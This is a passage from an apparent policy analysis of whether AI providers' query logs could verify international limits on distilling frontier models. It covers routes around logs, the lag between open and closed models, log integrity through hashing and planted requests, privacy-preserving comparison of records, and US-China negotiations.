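An investigator using the account details would look for a customer in Singapore or Japan. From the text, the investigator might conclude that the Chinese military was distilling Claude, when the user only wanted an answer. If Moonshot trained on the exchange, it distilled Claude using a request that someone else wrote.

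The conversations that Xiaomi replayed to Claude could mislead an investigator in the same way. Many came from users who had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. The requests contained personal details of hundreds of people in at least a dozen languages. To an investigator who saw only the content, they would seem to come from many programmers in different countries.

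Forwarding also added some state activity to Anthropic's log that the company would otherwise never have seen. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence, including working passwords for a government database. But Anthropic can log such activity only while the Chinese company forwards requests. If the user in Chengdu had downloaded Kimi's weights and run the model privately, neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would have had a record.

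### Conversations bought or found

A developer can also train on conversations that other people had with a model for their own reasons. Anthropic says that the conversations SenseTime bought came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Some relays sell access to Claude and then sell the saved conversations to AI developers.

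In these cases the log is accurate but unhelpful. It shows a real programmer working on a real problem at ordinary hours and paying with their own card. Tests for coordinated accounts find nothing because the accounts are not coordinated. Anthropic apparently learned of SenseTime's purchases only because SenseTime also used Claude to build its training software.

Other collections are public, including WildChat, the source of the traffic in Khilar's content tests. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, collected it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. OpenAI's log would show the institute as the customer, but not the people who later downloaded the data.

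Buying other people's conversations with a model is an imperfect substitute for querying it directly, because the buyer cannot choose the questions. In 2023, training on large numbers of shared ChatGPT conversations taught student models mostly style. Recordings of programming sessions are probably more useful because they contain whole tasks, including the files, the test results and the user's corrections, but they usually lack the model's full reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and Anthropic says this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

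A provider could trace some of this trade to its source. If a verifier obtained a copy of a training set, a provider that had kept the text of its exchanges could match the copy to accounts and work out which application had leaked the data. The provider still would not know who else had bought it. Matching would also fail for customers whose contracts require the provider to delete the text, an arrangement that Anthropic says some state-linked researchers have abused. Another sign of resale would be a student model that carries the provider's watermark when the log contains no matching campaign.

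### Teachers that no outside provider runs

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it as a teacher without creating a log that another company controls. Outsiders know that Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 as a teacher for its Inkling model because the company disclosed it. *Inkling* (2026) presents a model trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion parameters active for each token. According to the engineer Sebastian Raschka's summary of the release, the company then fine-tuned the model on data from its teachers, but most of the computing after pretraining went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

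Compute records would have caught a different part of this project. By the usual formula, Inkling's pretraining took

C ≈ 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just above the European threshold. An inspector should therefore have noticed the run, but would have learned nothing about the teacher. A developer can also skip pretraining altogether. The programming-tool company Cursor built its coding model directly on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*.

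The teacher may also fall below the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. If a developer fine-tunes a small student on answers from either model, the whole process, from the teacher's first training run to the finished student, can use less than 10²⁵ FLOP and leave no record in any provider's log.

Compute monitoring works better against a developer that has to build its own teacher. DeepSeek did this with R1, and Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models, according to 林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026). If the teacher is as large as the leading closed models, an inspector has a good chance of finding the training run that produced it. Each student trained afterwards takes far less compute, so an inspector who finds the teacher would have to assume that its owner can make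 as many students as it likes.

Using stolen weights doesn't create entries in the provider's query log either. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. Anyone with such a copy can read the full probabilities for every token and any reasoning the model writes, so a stolen copy is better for distillation than API access to the same model.

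An openly released student model can become a teacher for other models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic first accused the company of distilling Claude. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K2.5, which nobody has shown, then Inkling learned from Claude indirectly, through K2.5. Anthropic's log would contain the first transfer but not the second. An American company may therefore have benefited from a campaign that the American government condemns.

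The same could happen with Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so other developers can learn from it whether or not it was itself distilled. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics may be signs of distillation, but this is weak evidence, because a company that concentrated on programming would produce a similarly uneven model.

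### How far behind open models are

An open-weight teacher can replace a closed one only if it is nearly as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap since January was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

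Others have since measured the lag on particular skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber abilities. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two more estimates. The most recent figures come from a tracker that Raschka maintains, but the source for them here is HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of another outlet's article.

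| What the test measures | Published in 2026 | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| 70 separate cyber tasks | July | About 4 months for the best open model | The Decoder |
| A simulated 32-step attack on a company network | July | About 7 months | The Decoder |
| Length of tasks completed | September | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
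| Cyber ability, combined index | October | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, measured on each model's release | December | 2–6 months | HeadTopics |

The lag seems longer for the abilities that would worry a government most. AISI gives less weight to its simulated attack because the test used few scenarios, but Epoch's later cyber index also suggests a longer lag.

These figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers cannot prepare for, as on public ones. A four-month gap would then be closer to eight months. Part of that difference may arise because private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

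The lag also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag on that measure had grown to 93 days. Fable 5.2 was by then well ahead of both.

Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. A small group would therefore have to accept a weaker teacher or rent a better one from a hosting company, which would have its own log. A government or large company would not need to do either. With 64 chips as fast as an H100, running at 10% of their peak speed, it could use a teacher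 with 100 billion active parameters to produce the 4 billion tokens of a data set like R1-Distill's in about a day and a half.

### Which transfers still need a closed teacher

Mozilla found that open models matched or nearly matched closed ones in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models still led in reasoning, finding information in very long documents and complex agentic tasks. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its findings are consistent with AISI's results, in which open models did better on separate cyber tasks than on a long attack that required planning.

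The lead may not matter for many purposes. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough for the job, and that open models reached this level for practical work between April and July 2026. RedMonk had commercial software in mind, but a military user can reason the same way.

Developers can often adapt a model for a narrow military use without a closed model as a teacher. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta for intelligence work and military dialogue. The base model was already far behind the best closed models. Such a project most needs military data, which an American provider's model cannot supply. If the researchers want a teacher model to write practice questions or put documents into a standard format, they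 can use a current open model.

The Chengdu case is harder to interpret. The user evidently expected Kimi to be able to analyse surveillance data, but if Claude produced the answer, we can learn little from the case about how well Kimi would have done.

An autonomous system for attacking computer networks is more likely to have had a closed model as its teacher. Zhipu already had strong models of its own when it allegedly turned to American ones for cyber skills, and it kept trying after giving up on Fable. Its employees presumably would not have gone to this trouble if an open model had been as good.

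Even here, the exchanges in the log need not be about cyberattacks. Anthropic says its research shows that a student model distilled from a leading model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It has not published the experiments in enough detail for others to check, and it has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. If Anthropic is right, though, a military developer could take an open model that somebody else has already improved by general distillation and train it further on secret data, without any provider seeing that last step.

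### What a log without suspicious entries is worth

Coverage is the share of all capability transfers that pass through some provider's log. Let c be the coverage, d the chance that a provider recognises a transfer that does pass through its log, and p the verifier's initial estimate of the probability that a developer has made a forbidden transfer. If the providers report nothing, and assuming no false alarms, the probability falls to

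p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

If p = 30% and d = 80%, the lack of a report lowers the probability to about 8% with full coverage, about 20% with 50% coverage, and about 28% with 10% coverage. In the last case the verifier learns almost nothing, and even perfect detection would still leave the probability at about 28%.

Logs also cover concealed transfers less completely than the average for all developers. Most companies have no reason to hide and buy answers wherever it is convenient, but a developer that wants to conceal a transfer can choose the route with the least complete record.

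Coverage also depends on which ability the developer wants. Query logs are likely to record transfers of the newest abilities. If only closed models can carry out a certain kind of attack, a distiller has to get its examples from a closed model, unless it steals the weights or buys used conversations. Zhipu's alleged campaign fits this argument. Providers can also make distillation harder by limiting who may use their most capable models. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it doesn't sell to the general public.

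But this protection is temporary. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber ability, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It is unknown how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.3. If Anthropic's account is right, American providers' logs recorded Zhipu's purchases. But anyone can now train a student model on GLM-5.3 without buying anything from those providers. Another developer could therefore have waited for Zhipu to release the model instead of running its own distillation campaign.

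Query logs therefore cover each new ability only for a short time. Half a year of coverage may be enough for a government that wants to preserve a technological lead or give defenders time to repair their software, but it would do little for a treaty meant to keep militaries from acquiring an ability for a decade.

The period could become longer. If open models have kept up partly by distilling closed ones, better safeguards should slow them down. Some developers are also becoming less open. @IT reports that Meta kept Muse Spark closed after years of publishing Llama models, and that companies are generally taking longer to release weights after announcing a model. Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licences on their largest models, but a stricter licence does little to stop someone who runs the model in secret. However, AISI found that open models' lag in cyber ability had shrunk to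 four to seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Governments could try to extend the protection by restricting the publication of weights, but they would face strong opposition. When the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models the Chinese developers had allegedly distilled.

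## Whether another government could rely on a provider's logs

Premise 6 is that, once a provider has logged a transfer, recognised it and traced it to a developer, a verifier can obtain the log and trust it. If the United States and China had an agreement restricting such transfers, the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe an American company's private log. A third country would face the same decision if the United States asked it to join in sanctions. China might also suspect the American company that kept the log of letting a favoured customer extract an ability that the agreement covered.

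### Five requirements

Evidence that could settle such a dispute should meet five requirements.

1. It is complete. It contains every event of the kind it is supposed to record, or at least reveals where entries are missing.
2. It is authentic. The entries describe what really happened, and nobody has changed them since.
3. It is open to independent checking. A verifier can test it without relying on the party that produced it.
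4. It is timely. It arrives while the verifier can still do something about a violation.
5. It is obtainable without exposing users' private information or companies' trade secrets.

A complete log of a provider's exchanges can still miss most capability transfers, because developers have many routes that avoid the provider.

### Text that providers delete

Providers' privacy promises to customers limit what their logs can contain. Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI normally deleted the text of API exchanges after 30 days, and Google kept it for 55 days to look for abuse. Anthropic normally deleted exchanges within 30 days, but could keep them for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its rules. Providers keep account and billing records longer.

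A provider that notices a campaign while it is running can therefore save the evidence. If it notices six months later, it may have only account names, dates and token counts. Nobody could then search the requests for a shared template, or tell whether a customer was grading a student model or getting help with a spreadsheet.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store the text after answering. Providers offer these only to customers they have approved, so a distiller using a false name would struggle to get one. But if a relay used an approved company's stolen API key, that company's contract would presumably cover the relay's queries too. The provider can still scan the text as it passes and store a score for how suspicious it looked, but a verifier would not have the text to check that score against.

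*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes its framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which often responds to an ambiguous finding by counting a facility's nuclear material again. A recount is slow and expensive, but it is possible because the material is still there. A verifier of query logs could not recount exchanges that the provider had deleted.

An agreement could require providers to keep the text for several years, but every hospital, law firm and government office using the service would have to accept that its text stayed on file so that inspectors could look for distillers. This would be a bigger obstacle than storage. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens per minute, or about 260 trillion in a 30-day month. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about one petabyte of text a month, which a large technology company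 can easily store.

### What the customer actually received

Even a complete log can mislead if it records the model's original answer instead of the one the customer received. The two will differ if a provider follows the advice of the NSA, CISA and FBI to covertly alter its answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security lists changes such as shallower reasoning, an inconsistent style, and correct information reached by a different line of reasoning.

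Suppose a provider sends a customer 10,000 good solutions, becomes suspicious, and answers the next 90,000 requests with a much weaker model. A report of 100,000 exchanges with the strong model would exaggerate the transfer tenfold. To be useful to a verifier, a log must therefore record which model answered, what it wrote, what the provider changed, and what the provider finally sent. It should also record any watermark key, because an auditor who tested a student model for the wrong key would miss the watermark.

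The customer may have its own evidence of these changes. The agencies say that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If an accused developer produced answers that differed from the provider's log, a verifier would need a reliable record of the changes to judge which version was genuine.

The advice also creates a political difficulty, because an American provider that followed it would be deceiving some customers on the recommendation of its own government's security agencies while asking other governments to believe its records. The provider would have to tell any verifier about the changes, as the agencies already advise it to tell safety researchers.

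### The provider's interest

The provider is the main source of evidence in these cases, and it gains or loses from what it reports. In the February post accusing three Chinese competitors, Anthropic also called for rapid, coordinated action by industry and policymakers. After the accusation against Alibaba, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was asking for the government's help, and that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. An allegation can therefore support a request for new rules that would burden a competitor. Anthropic also has a reason to understate the problem, since investors may doubt the value of its lead if rivals can copy its models through ordinary accounts.

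Documents that cite providers' statements can make the evidence look more independent than it is. A footnote in Toner's April 2026 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee cites statements on distillation by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each statement is a provider's description of its own records. A foreign official who followed the citations would not find an outsider who had examined the logs.

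A provider's logs can be accurate even if the provider has an interest in the outcome. Courts often accept records that a company keeps in the ordinary course of business, partly because the company relies on them itself. A provider charges by the token, so if it invented 10 million exchanges, it would also have to explain the missing revenue. Banks and card companies hold their own records of the payments, which a verifier can use to check the dates and approximate volume of a purchase, but not the text of the exchanges. This check works badly if the operators paid with stolen cards or bought access through a relay.

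### When a court opened the logs

Outsiders have already obtained a large set of a provider's logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the case was later combined with those of other news publishers. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting conversations when users asked it to or when its retention period ended. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied to API customers as well as ordinary ChatGPT users, though OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

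The publishers wanted to see 120 million conversations but agreed to OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

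The case suggests that outsiders can inspect logs at a scale useful for verification. The publishers did not have to accept OpenAI's choice of relevant conversations, and the court limited who could see the material. In a distillation case, however, an investigator would need the identifying details that OpenAI had to remove, because they tie accounts to a developer. A better arrangement would replace each account, address and payment card with a consistent code. Inspectors could then see, for example, that 400 accounts shared three cards without learning whose they were, and ask for names only after finding a suspicious group.

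Random sampling also suits a copyright case better than a search for distillation, because the publishers wanted to estimate how often something happened across all of ChatGPT, and a verifier wants to find one customer. If the verifier received 20 million exchanges at random from a log of 40 billion, the sample would contain about 400 of the 800,000 exchanges needed for a data set like R1-Distill's, and about 30 of the 59,000 requests behind s1. Those 400 would make up 0.002% of the sample, and Khilar's detectors already failed when campaign accounts were 2.5% of the total. The verifier should instead sample whole accounts, or ask for every exchange from the accounts that its own tests find suspicious.

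The process also took just over two years from the newspaper's complaint to Stein's ruling, whereas s1 trained in 26 minutes. And the process depended on a judge who could punish OpenAI for disobeying. No court has that power over both an American provider and the Chinese government, so an agreement would have to set out in advance what inspectors could demand and how quickly.

Earlier in the case, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on two of its virtual machines. In November 2024, its engineers erased the search results stored on one of them. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they had to redo much of the work. Inspectors who work inside a provider's systems should be able to keep a protected copy of their findings.

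### Hashes and planted requests

A provider can make later tampering easy to detect by publishing a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A verifier who received the log a year later could recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

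The provider could prove that an exchange was in its log without revealing other users' text. It would hash each exchange separately, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash was left to publish. To prove that one exchange belonged to a day's log of 100 million, it would need to disclose only that exchange and 27 other hashes. Anthropic could have used hashing to support its claim that it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released its model. Publishing a hash of its findings before the release would have let Anthropic prove the timing later without warning MiniMax.

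A hash can reveal changes made to a log after the provider computed the hash, but not exchanges that the provider left out or made up beforehand. API keys do not prevent a provider from inventing exchanges, because customers send the key with every request and the provider can copy it into a false entry. If customers instead signed each request with a private key that never left their own computers, the provider could not forge their requests, although an account opened under a false name would still be traceable only to that name.

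To detect omissions, an auditor could secretly make requests through ordinary accounts and check whether they appear in the log. If the provider leaves out a random share f of all exchanges, and the auditor plants k requests, the chance that at least one planted request is missing is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 1% and 300 planted requests, this comes to about 95%. The method would catch a provider that was careless or discarded records on a large scale. It would not catch one that deleted only a favoured customer's exchanges, since all the auditor's requests would still be in the log. Signed receipts have a similar limit. If a provider gave every customer a receipt for each exchange, a customer whose receipt had no matching log entry could prove the omission, but a distiller that benefits from the omission has no reason to come forward.

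### Comparing the log with the provider's chips

Every answer takes computing, so a verifier could compare the log with how long the provider's chips have run. It would multiply the number of logged tokens by the operations each takes, about two per model parameter, and estimate the processor time required. If the chips had run for much longer than that estimate, the provider would have to account for the difference.

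This could expose a provider that hid a tenth of its traffic, but not one that hid only a single distillation data set. At the rate OpenAI gave in October 2025, the 4 billion tokens in the R1-Distill example equal 40 seconds of API traffic, or 0.0015% of a month's total. That share has presumably fallen as traffic has grown.

The comparison cannot be anywhere near that precise. The computing needed for a token depends on the length of the conversation, how many requests the chips handle together, and whether they can reuse earlier work. The provider may also use the same chips for research and for training its own models. If inspectors could bring the error down to 1%, 2.6 trillion of 260 trillion tokens could still go unaccounted for, enough for 650 such data sets. Even the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, at an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, would be about 0.1% of the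 traffic on a service of that size.

### An auditor and a second record

A neutral auditor would reduce the need to trust the provider. It could run its own detection software on the provider's machines, plant requests, check the hashes, and report only the results. Both governments would have to accept the auditor's staff, and the provider would have to let those staff see how it detects distillers. If those methods leaked, distillers could adapt.

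No such auditor exists, but people are discussing similar arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each leading laboratory with the access of an employee. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, notes that this is not current American regulation. Amodei's evaluators would follow a model's training and test it for dangerous capabilities. They could presumably examine query logs too if their mandate allowed it. However, the Chinese government would not automatically consider an evaluator neutral if an American company had invited it in.

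Zhao also notes that China's rules for generative AI services let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer such services to the public. If both governments cooperated, they could compare the provider's log of the answers a customer bought with the developer's training data, and establish whether those answers went into a model. Nearly every accusation so far lacks that evidence.

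A provider and a regulator could compare their files without showing them to each other by using a technique called private set intersection. Each party encrypts its list, and they learn which items appear on both lists but nothing about the others. The provider could enter the answers it sold to suspected accounts, and the regulator could enter the passages in a developer's training data. Several hundred thousand matches between long passages would be hard to explain by chance, though the developer might have got the text from a data seller.

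The comparison would fail if the developer had reworded the answers, because the basic technique finds only exact matches. The developer could also give the regulator an incomplete file. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed methods for checking that a given dataset produced a given model, but these require a detailed record of the training run. The Chinese rules that Zhao describes apply to companies because they serve the public, so they give regulators no access to military projects.

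### Sharing among companies and governments

The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate their records to catch distillers that spread their purchases over several companies. Help Net Security lists network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns among the details to share. Companies can share these without handing over their customers' text, so sharing them intrudes much less on privacy.

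Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members share information about threats to their models, and in 2026 they began to share information about distillation. The White House promised in April to share information as well, but did not answer Security Management's request for details.

Sharing information between companies does more to make their records complete than to make their findings independent. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a network address and OpenAI then bans the accounts that use it, the ban does not confirm that Anthropic was right. The evidence would be more convincing if each company analysed its own records and published a hash of its findings before the two compared them. An overlap would then support both companies' findings, because neither could have copied the other's.

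All the founding members are American, and the cooperation proposed in the advisory would extend to private industry and "allied nations". An ally could learn much from such an arrangement. China would not be included, and might reasonably see a shared list of suspects as a joint accusation by its competitors.

### Logs that contain other people's secrets

Privacy is harder to protect in an audit of these logs than in most business audits. According to Exame, Anthropic said that some exchanges in the campaigns contained sensitive information about individual users, large multinational companies and people linked to states. Much of this information belonged to people who had never chosen to use Claude, because a Chinese company had forwarded their requests to it.

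If Anthropic gave Chinese inspectors the full text of such a campaign, it would pass foreign companies' secrets to a government that might want them. If American officials read the same text, they might learn about Chinese surveillance, as Anthropic did from the user in Chengdu. Whatever its view of distillation, Beijing would have good reason to oppose an inspection system that gave Washington a legal right to read Chinese users' requests. Inspectors could begin with coded account details and request the text of only a few exchanges, but they would still have to read some text to distinguish distillation from other bulk use.

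### What verification proposals measure

The best-known proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly deal with chips and data centres. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections and devices built into chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concentrates on rules for large-scale development and deployment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also focus mainly on hardware. This is a sensible way to verify a limit on large training runs, but it does not cover buying a model's answers through an API.

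Even a strict limit on computing could leave the training of a distilled student outside monitored facilities. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and later-stage training above 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The s1 model was trained on exactly 16 H100s, so its cluster would not have required monitoring. The treaty's restrictions would, however, make strong new teachers much harder to build.

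Some of the proposals contain methods that would suit distillation better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers systems that rely on whistleblowers. An employee of the student model's developer may know whether the company trained on the provider's answers, which the logs do not record, and an engineer with a copy of the training instructions could supply evidence of it. But a government cannot count on a whistleblower in every company, and it would have to protect the ones who came forward.

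*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests inference classifiers, which would examine a model's work as it happens, much like the filters companies already use to find harmful requests. An agreement could require every provider to run a classifier that looks for distillation, and inspectors would check that it was running and unaltered. Inspectors would not need to read the exchanges, and providers would not need to keep the text. The evidence would be only as reliable as the classifier, however, and a zero-retention customer flagged by mistake would have no stored text to prove its innocence.

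### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Governments would have to negotiate any such arrangement, and the United States and China now have a forum for doing so. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed at their September summit to set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Distillation had been a source of conflict, and KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported accusations and threats of sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

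The dialogue's public agenda has been about other risks. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, he reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also warned about dangerous Chinese models, but his account there included no agreement on distillation. In its own account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which found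 no major breakthrough.

The subject has instead come up in regulatory talks and in threats. American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. That month, Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes his post and reports, citing one source, that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. Their question is more promising than the threat because an answer would give negotiators a Chinese definition to compare with the providers' terms.

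The US government can put a Chinese company on the Entity List without the Chinese government's agreement. It only has to convince its own officials, who can privately ask American providers for more evidence. The full set of requirements matters when the accused government, or a neutral one, also has to accept the finding.

The incident channel might help build the necessary institutions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks the channel would probably need technical staff, and that its survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. An exchange of evidence about distillation would need all of this too. But the two governments have much less reason to be candid about distillation, because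 reporting it means accusing one country of taking something from the other, whereas an AI agent that escapes human control endangers both.

Informal talks between experts may be a better place to start. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told KPBS that the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control was possible only because of years of such quiet talks. Experts could test a method such as private set intersection on harmless data from both countries before either government had to rely on it in a dispute.

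### Query logs beside compute records

| | Query logs | Compute records |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Providers often delete text within weeks, and some never store it. Nobody can recount deleted exchanges. | Inspectors can count chips again, but need past records to know how developers used them. |
| Authentic | A hash reveals later changes but not earlier omissions or inventions. The log must include altered answers. | A developer can mislabel its work. Chips with secure reporting would help, but are not yet in general use for this. |
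| Open to independent checking | Payments confirm some dates and volumes. Watermarks and training files might confirm more. | Power use, satellite images and chip sales offer outside checks on large sites. |
| Timely | A provider can notice a campaign within hours. A foreign verifier may wait months or years. | A large run lasts weeks or months. Training a distilled student can take minutes or days. |
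| Obtainable without exposure | Logs contain users' text and reveal the provider's detection methods. | Records contain little personal text but can reveal a developer's research and plans. |
| Coverage | Purchases from that provider, but not open-weight teachers, stolen weights or resold conversations. | Large training runs from any source of data, but very few small distillation runs. |

A verifier also has to monitor compute where the student model is trained, whereas the teacher model's provider holds the query logs. The United States can therefore investigate a suspected Chinese distiller through American companies, without asking China to admit inspectors. That makes logs unusually convenient for the accuser, and gives the accused government little reason to trust them unless it gets access too.

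An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA, some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Their applications could give the American government a partial view of how much computing Chinese developers use abroad, again without China's consent, but would not reveal small distillation runs.
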